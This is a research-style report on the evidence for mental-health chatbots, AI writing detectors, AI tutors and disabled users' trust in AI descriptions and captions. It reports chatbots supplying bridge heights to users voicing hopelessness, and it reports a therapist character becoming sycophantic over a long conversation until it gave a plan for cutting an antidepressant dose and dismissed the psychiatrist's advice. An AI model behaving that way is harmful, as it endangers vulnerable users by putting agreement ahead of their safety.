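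The chatbot reduced students' anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than in an untreated waiting-list group, so group therapy did no better than no treatment (2.15 − 2.17 = −0.02). A company could truthfully advertise that the chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy, even though the therapy had no measurable effect on these students' anxiety.

This may be because the sessions didn't suit the students, or because the students attended too few of them. Group therapy did seem to help with well-being. On that measure, the AI group led group therapy by 5.72 points and the waiting list by 9.16, which puts group therapy about 3.4 points ahead of the waiting list. Either way, we can learn little from the result about how a chatbot would compare with a form of therapy that was working well.

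The comparison with the waiting list is more useful. Anxiety was lower in the AI group, and depression fell by 1.99 points more than in the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups. The study had almost a thousand participants and is the strongest evidence so far that a conversational AI can modestly reduce some symptoms.

Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI also used it more and improved more. The researchers suggest that the bond contributes to the benefit. The bond could also be a result of the benefit, since people probably feel warmer towards a tool that is already helping them.

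### A therapy bot against ChatGPT

Makers of purpose-built bots imply that the special design is worth having. Kuta (2026) tested that directly in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. In the study, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that leads people through solution-focused therapy, a short method built around finding a small next step. Another 60 were told to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks.

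The trial reported its results as Cohen's *d*, which makes scores from different questionnaires comparable. It is the difference between two groups' changes, divided by the spread of scores at the start. On the main depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than the control group, and the spread was about 5.7 points, so *d* was 0.47. A minus sign in the table means fewer symptoms, except in the last row, where higher scores are better.

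| Measure | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (main questionnaire) | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Only the first two numbers in the top row were statistically significant. On that measure, the therapy bot and the general chatbot performed almost equally.

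The trial does not show that ChatMind and ChatGPT work equally well. The confidence interval for the difference in depression ran from −0.46 to 0.39, which is compatible with a useful advantage for either chatbot. This was a pilot study, and its planners had calculated the sample size to detect only a very large effect. The result does not support advertising ChatMind as better than ChatGPT.

Dropouts make the numbers even less certain. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but the participant table implies 71, so between 37% and 52% left early. The study recruited partly through VOS, a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and participants were keen on AI from the start. Those with a more positive attitude to AI were also more likely to stay.

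The average benefits were also small. The improvements of 2.67 and 2.47 points on the depression questionnaire were both below about 3.3, a common estimate of the smallest change that matters to a patient. Some people may still have noticed a difference, because an average of 2.67 can combine large improvements in some people with none in others.

Greene-Sanders (2026), in *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a report by the research service of the US Congress, notes that much of what is known about such chatbots comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. Kuta followed people for three weeks, and even the Israeli trial, with its three-month follow-up, ended within seven months. Many people with depression have it more than once, so a few weeks of lower scores is a limited result.

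### Who was left out

Kuta accepted only native English speakers aged 18 or over and excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. That was responsible for an early trial, but it means the result doesn't cover people in treatment, including those who might use a bot between appointments. Shoshani and colleagues recruited university students with an average age of 23. Therabot's participants had diagnosed conditions or a raised risk of an eating disorder, but the trial was not designed to show how the bot would work for people with psychosis or mania.

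None of the three trials included children, although GAO's figure for use by young people starts at age 12. A company that cites one of these trials on a page open to everyone overclaims as Workado did with its detector.

### Replies in a crisis

Chatbots often recognise a crisis when the user names it. In a November 2025 test by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, they responded well to short prompts with clear warning signs but worse in long, realistic conversations. For example, Dataconomy's *why your lonely teenager should never trust chatgpt with their mental health* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed testers to mental health resources when they used the term "self-cutting", but suggested pharmacy products when a tester described "scratching" to cope, which had left scars.

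Two of the companies responded that the test ignored features they had built to protect users, according to Education Week (2025). This is a fair point if those features would have been active for a real teenager, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot's reply changed with the choice of word.

In a 2025 Stanford study summarised by PhillyVoice, Moore and colleagues found a similar weakness. Chatbots failed to challenge suicidal thinking and in some cases supplied the heights of bridges. An ordinarily harmless question about bridges is alarming when it comes from someone who has just described losing hope, so the model has to connect the two. The chatbots also showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with some other conditions, which might discourage them from seeking care. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by the Consumer Federation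 of America, larger and newer models had these problems too.

Chatbots can also become less safe over long conversations. When a user talked about stopping the antidepressant Prozac, one of Hengesbach and Winters' therapist characters first asked about side effects and whether the user had told their doctor. About 50 messages later, it gave a plan for cutting the dose. Fewer than 20 messages after that, when the user mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was good for them, it replied "Forget the professional advice for a moment". The psychiatrist character took longer but also gave a plan.

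Each reply from a model depends partly on what has already been said, so a long run of sympathetic messages about how bad the drug is makes another one more likely. Models also tend to agree with and flatter the user, which is called sycophancy. GAO warns that no single setting turns this off. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and said it was working on the problem. Tests on single questions are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe in a long conversation.

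There is less evidence about the models people use now. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a February 2026 study in which 16 doctors assessed 888 chatbot answers to ordinary medical questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. Those questions were mostly about physical illness, and newer models may well handle a crisis better. But the blog also describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review identified 22 types of harm and concluded that it is still unclear how often they occur.

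### Why trials say little about rare harm

Kuta reported no safety incidents among the participants, 104 of whom were assigned to a chatbot. That is reassuring, but a group this small can't rule out uncommon harms. When something happens to none of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 104 people, that is 2.9%, or roughly one user in 35. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 users with no incidents, and they would have to include people prone to crises.

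Supervision also affects what a trial can show. Dartmouth's researchers checked Therabot's conversations and were ready to step in if a participant was in danger or the software gave a poor response. Heinz said they did not see this often. Supervision was the right precaution, but it meant the trial tested a chatbot with clinicians watching over it. If a company sold the chatbot without that supervision, it would be less safe, and the trial's safety record wouldn't apply.

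In an older case, from 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Researchers had designed and tested Tessa with prewritten replies, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI, so the version people were using was no longer the one tested.

### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

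Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with their chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the first major case, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, to proceed. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, so no jury will decide whether its product caused the deaths. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases on an app company's website, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

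In another ongoing case, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers an ongoing case claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. These allegations are unproven, and even if they are all true, they can't show how common such harm is, because people don't sue over conversations that helped them.

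### What the FDA has and hasn't approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. GAO reports that, as of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. By November 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the minutes of an FDA advisory committee meeting that month.

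Two companies advertise that their therapy bots have an FDA designation that allows a faster review. The designation doesn't guarantee authorisation, as GAO points out, but a worried customer could easily mistake it for approval.

At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that would diagnose and treat major depression in adults and children. RAPS's *medical groups make recommendations* (2025) reports that some of the questions left the panel speechless. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the agency to require at least two good randomised trials before a therapy bot could go on sale, and its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026) suggests that these might compare the bot with licensed therapists or with drugs. Such a trial could properly test Jacobson's comparison.

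In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency asks how it should assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, but it doesn't set any new rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

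A company can often stay outside this system by calling its product a wellness app. Worst Pills, Best Pills notes that the line between the two categories is increasingly uncertain. Words such as "support" and "companion" avoid a medical claim that the company would have to prove, but someone who is depressed may still understand them as one. The FTC still requires the company to substantiate whatever it does claim.

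### State bans on AI therapy

States have moved faster. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills nationwide in 2026, of which 16 became law. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ. Illinois's, for example, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but doesn't let AI conduct therapy.

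A ban on AI therapy deals well with false qualifications, because a company that may not offer therapy cannot justify a character with an invented licence number. The evidence on symptoms supports a ban less well. The trials suggest that some adults with mild or moderate problems benefit modestly, and Dartmouth's researchers estimate that the US has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

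Bans may also move people to a different chatbot more often than they stop people from using one. The maker of a purpose-built bot advertises it as help for depression, so regulators can easily find it, and the maker may withdraw it from the state. Someone in Illinois can still describe the same problem to a general chatbot. If Kuta's small trial is a guide, they may get about as much relief, but they will be relying on safeguards that the developer built for every kind of conversation and that can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

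## How reliable are AI detectors and tutors for disabled students and second-language writers?

Teachers use AI detectors to help decide whether a student wrote an essay, and students use AI tutors and writing aids. In recent tests, the best-known commercial detectors rarely flagged text that people had written unaided, but they often flagged text that people had written and then polished with AI. Almost nobody has measured how accurate the detectors are on text by disabled writers, and trials of AI tutors rarely report results for disabled students.

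*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that two-thirds of American teachers regularly used AI detectors.

### How a detector scores a text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

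perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/12, the perplexity is 12, as if the model were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens each time. Language models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity. A detector can therefore flag any text whose perplexity is below some cut-off.

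People also write predictable sentences, such as "There are many advantages and disadvantages." A student with a small vocabulary, or one who follows a template that a teacher recommended, may therefore get a low score for honest work. Some detectors also look for "burstiness", or variation in sentence length and structure, so an even style counts against the writer.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. They can learn any difference between the two sets, including differences in style that are unrelated to whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

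A detector's score can be hard to interpret. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. Turnitin's detector, which many universities use, reports the share of the text, so a score of 100% doesn't mean a 100% probability that AI wrote the essay. A detector also can't give a teacher evidence like the copied passage that plagiarism software can show.

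### Why a low error rate can still produce many false accusations

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. Its detector flags 90% of the AI essays and has a false positive rate of 2%, meaning it also flags 2% of the 900 essays that students wrote. It therefore flags 90 essays correctly and 18 wrongly, so one flag in six is wrong. With a false positive rate of 10%, it would wrongly flag 90 essays, and half of its flags would be wrong.

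The share of wrong flags also depends on how many students used AI:

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Innocent students flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 2% | 450 | 10 | 98% |

A flag from an AI detector is weakest as evidence in a class where nearly everyone is honest. Flags are more likely to be right as more students use AI, but an honest student who is flagged is still wrongly suspected.

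At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), if the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because people tend to keep the same writing style. Most students might therefore never get a false flag, while a few get several, and a university may treat a second flag as a repeat offence.

### Second-language writers

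The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written as practice for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

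The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL writers' word choices sound more native, and the average rate at which detectors flagged their essays as AI-written fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. ChatGPT had rewritten both sets, so the detectors were responding at least partly to style.

This small study tested seven early detectors, most of which used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Turnitin, whose detector was not tested, objected that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, too short for its product to score.

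Later studies differ on how much of the problem remains. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the same two sets of essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap had narrowed but was still large. The TOEFL essays were more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 12 compared with 20 for the American essays, but Plagramme's scores barely correlated with predictability. Something else about the essays, possibly their length, must have caused the flags.

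The same study found no consistent bias in Czech. Essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers, probably because Czech has complicated word endings and misspelt words are hard for a language model to predict. A test of bias in one language is therefore weak evidence about bias in another.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found no such bias in a much larger set of English essays. The researchers ran GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. It flagged almost none of those from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and they counted only its high-confidence flags. The essays were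 250 to 500 words long, and applicants to a competitive program probably write better English than many second-language students.

By the 2025 application cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Earlier essays showed no such gap, so most of it probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants. A higher flag rate for one group doesn't prove that a detector is biased unless the essays are known to be written by humans.

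Results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged every manuscript as AI-written, and another flagged almost none. A rate of 100% suggests a badly chosen cut-off more than bias against non-native writers, and the study had no native writers for comparison. But a teacher who picks a free detector could easily end up with a bad one.

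Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. After editing, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. Human help with English can therefore change a student's score in either direction. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

### What Turnitin claims

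Turnitin says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the detector reports at least 20% AI writing. It tested the detector on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin has given a false positive rate of 4% for single sentences. A highlighted sentence is therefore weaker evidence than the score for a whole document. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that teachers found the two measures confusing.

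In its reply to Liang and colleagues, Turnitin described a test on up to 2,000 texts at each length from each group, native and non-native writers. For texts of 300 words or more, it found no statistically significant difference between the groups' false positive rates, although both were slightly above the 1% target. For shorter texts, the difference was larger and the rates were clearly above the target. Turnitin had already, sensibly, stopped scoring submissions under 300 words. But it ran this test itself, and it declined to let Bloomberg test its service.

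Some outside evidence now supports Turnitin. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, who put 81 essays through Turnitin. It flagged none of the essays written entirely by people. It did worse on mixed essays, often overstating the AI share when it was really 15% to 40% and understating it when it was 70% or more. Turnitin replied that the sample was small and artificial, and that it deliberately lets some AI text through to avoid false accusations.

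Some universities considered even a 1% false-positive rate too high. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023, citing a projection that the software would wrongly flag hundreds of student papers.

Without the software, teachers have to rely on their own judgment, which may be worse. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate essays for signs of AI, about half of them written by AI. The officers rated an AI essay as more likely to be AI than a human one about 70% of the time. Of the essays they thought were probably AI, GPTZero classed about a third as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

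### Students who use AI as a writing aid

A dyslexic student may use AI to tidy up sentences, and a second-language writer may use it to fix awkward phrases. Some teachers allow this, but a detector can't distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the two detectors also flagged none of 200 human-written texts. With samples of these sizes, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1% or 1.5%, but these results are far better than the rates from 2023.

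Karr and colleagues then asked a Gemini model to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved older abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. When the researchers put AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. A student who openly uses AI to polish their own work may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats with AI and disguises the text.

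The prompt let the model change more than grammar, so these rates probably overstate the risk from a simple grammar checker. The detectors also correctly flagged that AI had changed the wording. A teacher would be wrong to take that flag as proof that the student hadn't done the work.

### Autistic and dyslexic writers

Autistic students have reported false accusations of using AI, and some blame their formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley tested this idea by running a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, so the researchers also compared posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, or five more false flags per 1,000 posts from the autism forums, assuming people wrote all the posts.

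The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about classrooms. The researchers inferred whether writers were autistic from the forum they posted in, so both groups may include mislabelled writers, which could have made a real difference look smaller. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Low perplexity doesn't explain the result, since the posts from the autism forums were about as unpredictable as the rest.

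No one seems to have published a false positive rate for dyslexic writers. Spelling mistakes might make their essays less predictable and so less likely to be flagged, but a spellchecker would remove that effect. For dyslexia and most other conditions, the evidence consists of individual cases.

The best documented case is that of Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York. According to Newsday, he has had treatment since early childhood for language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. LongIsland.com's *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* also describes him as autistic. In his first semester, in 2024, he wrote a history paper with help from a tutor in the university's support program for disabled students. Turnitin scored the paper as 100% AI, and his professor gave it a zero.

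Two other detectors classed the paper as human-written, but the university upheld the accusation. The official who made that decision also rejected Newby's appeal. In January 2026 a judge ordered Adelphi to clear his record, calling its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he hadn't used AI, but the passages Newsday quotes from the ruling mainly criticise how the university handled the case.

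Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his own experience. The professor had written that the paper lacked the voice of Newby "or any college student". Disability support can itself raise this suspicion, because a student who spends hours revising with a tutor may hand in work that doesn't sound like them. Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on the case, which few students could afford.

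Vendors could measure error rates for disabled students by collecting essays that these students wrote under supervision. The FTC's order against Workado requires that company to have evidence for its accuracy claims, but a vendor that makes no claim about dyslexic writers doesn't need evidence about them.

### AI tutors

The evidence on tutors is growing quickly but is still thin. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52 met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect. Many of the others did not try to show causation, but even among 201 recent papers with a suitable design, the reviewers accepted only 32.

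The reviewers found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work. Neither use helped consistently. Four of the school studies show how much results vary:

| Pupils | What they used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,997 in the US, grades 6–8 | AI hints and explanations on a maths platform | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
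| 2,045 in the US, grade 6 | Reading and writing lessons with AI feedback | About 8 points higher on a state English test |
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini tutor, in pairs, with a teacher | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 391 in Germany, grades 10–11 | AI feedback on English essays, compared with a teacher's | No significant difference in writing |

The American English study did not assign pupils at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of its result. Google helped run the Sierra Leone trial of its own product. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more in that trial, so a tutor may not help those who struggle most.

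In the German trial, AI feedback seemed to serve pupils writing in a foreign language about as well as a teacher's feedback did. This is encouraging for second-language writers, but finding no difference among 391 pupils doesn't prove that none exists.

Students are often poor judges of whether a tutor is working. In a trial with 344 pupils in England, those who studied with only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a very old model now, but several newer studies also found that students enjoyed an AI tool without learning more. A vendor's satisfaction ratings may therefore be accurate and still mislead schools about how much students learn.

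### Disabled pupils in the trials

None of the review's 52 short sample descriptions mentions disability. The studies may still have included disabled pupils, and some of the full papers may report on them. About 15% of pupils in American public schools receive special education, so a typical group of 6,997 would include roughly 1,000. In a trial of that size, researchers could compare those pupils' results with everyone else's at little extra cost.

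The results might well differ for disabled students. An AI tutor that explains everything in long paragraphs might help most of a class but be nearly useless to a dyslexic pupil. Another might help an autistic pupil more than anyone else, because it will answer the same question ten times. The reviewers say substantial uncertainty remains about which students benefit and whether AI reduces inequality.

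### Software that drafts education plans

In the United States, a student who qualifies for special education has a legal right to an individualized education program (IEP), a written plan that sets goals for the student and lists the help the school must provide. Writing one takes a long time, so software that produces a first draft appeals to teachers.

None of the 12 studies of tools for educators in the Stanford review tested such software, but they give some reason to think it could save time. Science teachers in England who used ChatGPT spent 31% less time preparing lessons, with no detected loss of quality.

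Teachers have to check the materials an AI tool drafts. In a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, teachers mostly used an AI tool to generate materials and accepted them with few changes. Their students became less motivated, and exam scores fell among students whose teachers had been getting below-average results. The trial didn't show that light editing caused either effect.

A poor IEP may be even harder to notice than a poor lesson. A draft could set goals that suit many children with the same diagnosis but not the child it is for. Parents who have never seen another plan might well accept it, and the child could go a year with the wrong help.

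### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

A school district can also buy a product that its supplier can't sustain. The Los Angeles Unified School District serves more than 500,000 students, according to Daily Bruin's *LAUSD's AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students* (2026). In March 2024 it launched a chatbot called Ed and promoted it as a personal assistant for every student. Ed was supposed to combine information such as grades and attendance, then guide each child towards the right help.

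The supplier was AllHere, a small start-up whose earlier product sent families messages about school attendance. Its contract was worth up to $6 million, and the district paid about half. About three months after the launch, AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched off the chatbot.

The promise failed because the company couldn't keep Ed running, which shows little about how accurate the chatbot's answers were. Testing those answers would not have revealed the problem. For a disabled pupil, losing a tool they have learned to depend on can be as serious as getting wrong answers from it. A district could reduce that risk by starting with a few schools, checking the supplier's finances and keeping its existing support in place.

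In September 2026 the district blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The block protects students from bad AI tutors and makes it harder to cheat. Unless the district makes exceptions, it also takes away tools that could simplify a text for a dyslexic student or explain a task to one still learning English.

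## Can people who depend on a tool tell when it is wrong?

People who depend on a tool often can't tell when it is wrong. They catch errors that clash with something they already know, such as the claim that a tube of cream contains tablets, but they miss many that fit what they expect. In one experiment, they felt sure about most of the wrong answers they accepted.

### What users report

In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults about AI, 1,070 of them disabled. In August 2026 Hanuschock and Silverman published an analysis of the answers about assistive uses. One question was whether the AI had made a mistake that hurt the user:

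| Tool | Users | Number | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | Blind or low vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
| Image descriptions | Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 (8%) |
| Image descriptions | Nondisabled | 164 | 15 (9%) |
| Captions | Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 (24%) |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 (12%) |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 315 | 14 (4%) |

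(The published analysis gives 15% for the hearing disabled caption users, but 57 of 473 is 12%.)

Captions gave one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another person wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." The examples of harm also include near misses. The person with the tablets caught the mistake, and so did someone whose AI tool gave wrong information for a tax form.

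Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call descriptions mostly or extremely accurate (68% versus 59%), but less likely to call captions mostly accurate (50% versus 59%).

Silverman offered an explanation, which she called a "working hypothesis", in an August 2026 episode of AccessWorld, AFB's podcast. A wrong description can still sound confident and coherent, so a blind listener has no reason to doubt it. But a faulty caption tends to contain nonsense or an obviously wrong word, so the reader notices.

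The part about descriptions is plausible, but the part about captions is weaker. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers can tell good captions from bad ones, as they did in the German study by Kuhn and colleagues. But someone can see that captions are poor without knowing which words are wrong, since a wrong date for a ceremony, for example, reads as smoothly as the right one. *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) warns that even a very low error rate can mislead people who rely on captions alone, especially when the errors involve specialist terms or words that sound alike.

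The survey groups don't fit the explanation well either. Only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. Even if none of those 54 called captions mostly accurate, only about 56% of the other disabled users did, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. At least part of the difference in ratings therefore comes from disabled people who are not deaf or hard of hearing. Some of them may have speech that captions transcribe badly, or may need captions to follow what they hear.

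### Why the harm figures are hard to interpret

Blind users meet more errors partly because they use descriptions more. In the survey, 51% of them used descriptions daily, compared with 9% of sighted users. Suppose "daily" means seven uses a week, "weekly" means one, and anything rarer means one a month. Blind users then use descriptions nearly four times as often as sighted users, but they were only 2.4 times as likely to report harm. On this rough estimate, they reported less harm per use. (The published frequencies for sighted users add up to 110%, but correcting them would hardly change the result.)

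By the same calculation, deaf and hard-of-hearing people use captions about twice as often as hearing people and report harm 2.7 times as often, so frequency of use could explain most of that difference too. The deaf and hard-of-hearing sample is also very small, with 13 reports from 54 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%.

The groups also use the tools for different things. About three-quarters of blind users asked for details about objects, such as what was in a can, and some used the tools to read medical or financial papers, where a mistake does more harm.

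Self-reporting probably biases the figures in the other direction, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. Someone who followed a wrong cooking time and blamed the oven would answer "no". If blind users notice fewer errors than sighted users, the survey understates how much more harm blind users suffer.

The survey is good evidence that many blind and deaf users have encountered a harmful or nearly harmful error. It can't measure how many errors they miss, because that requires an experiment in which the researchers know the right answers.

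### Experiments on noticing errors

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with images that Microsoft software had described. Four of the descriptions were completely wrong. The researchers told participants to expect mistakes, and some of the descriptions were worded as uncertain.

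In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the description was of a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet with the description by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said that she only half trusted such descriptions and asked her daughter to check pictures before she shared them. But she said she would probably have retweeted this one, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

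Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, which the software described as a person holding a tennis racquet. A participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

The researchers then tested ten tweets online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. On a three-point scale, participants rated their trust at an average of 1.9 for descriptions that clashed with the tweet and 2.0 for those that fitted it. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Wording that stressed possible error made people somewhat more suspicious of the mismatches.

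People explained away even absurd errors from that software, which is long obsolete. A current model would be unlikely to mistake Clinton for a skateboarder, but the errors it does make usually fit the context better, which makes them harder to notice.

In Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, which also used an older kind of model, 12 blind and low-vision people caught about half of an app's errors. Most worryingly, participants felt certain or very certain in 84% of the trials in which they accepted a wrong label and 90% of those in which they accepted a right one, so their sense of certainty was of very little help in spotting errors. Yet eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

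Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice during the session. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did decide faster, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. They might learn more over months of use.

The test was easier than daily life in one respect, because participants knew which 15 products they had been given. One person noticed a mistake only because the app called two similar cans of sparkling water "apricot" and she knew one was mango. Someone with a single can at home would not have had that clue.

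### Trust in newer tools

Evidence about newer tools comes mostly from interviews, which are better at showing what people think of a tool than how many errors they catch. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, spoke to 19 blind users of generative AI. Several thought ChatGPT was right at least 90% of the time. Even those more sceptical of AI tended to trust Be My AI's image descriptions, because the descriptions seemed detailed enough and meant they didn't have to ask a sighted person.

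The independence a tool gives people is a good reason to use it, but they have little reason to trust a description just because it is detailed. A model can produce false details as easily as true ones, and a longer description contains more claims that could be wrong.

Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026), a later interview study, sounded warier. One checked anything needed for work because "there could be a hallucination". Users may well have become more careful as they learned about these errors. But the participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study whose daughter helped her also sounded careful, and she still believed there was a skateboarder.

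Sighted people also have trouble telling when a chatbot is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots to find information were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Some thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". The main difference for blind users is that they have fewer ways to discover the mistake afterwards.

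### Blaming the photograph

When a description is wrong, blind users often suspect their own photography. All of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected a poor or unclear picture, even with a photograph the researchers had supplied. It showed a man with a white cane in one hand and a dog's lead in the other. Be My AI mixed up which hand held which, and one participant wondered whether uploading the picture had flipped it, though it had not.

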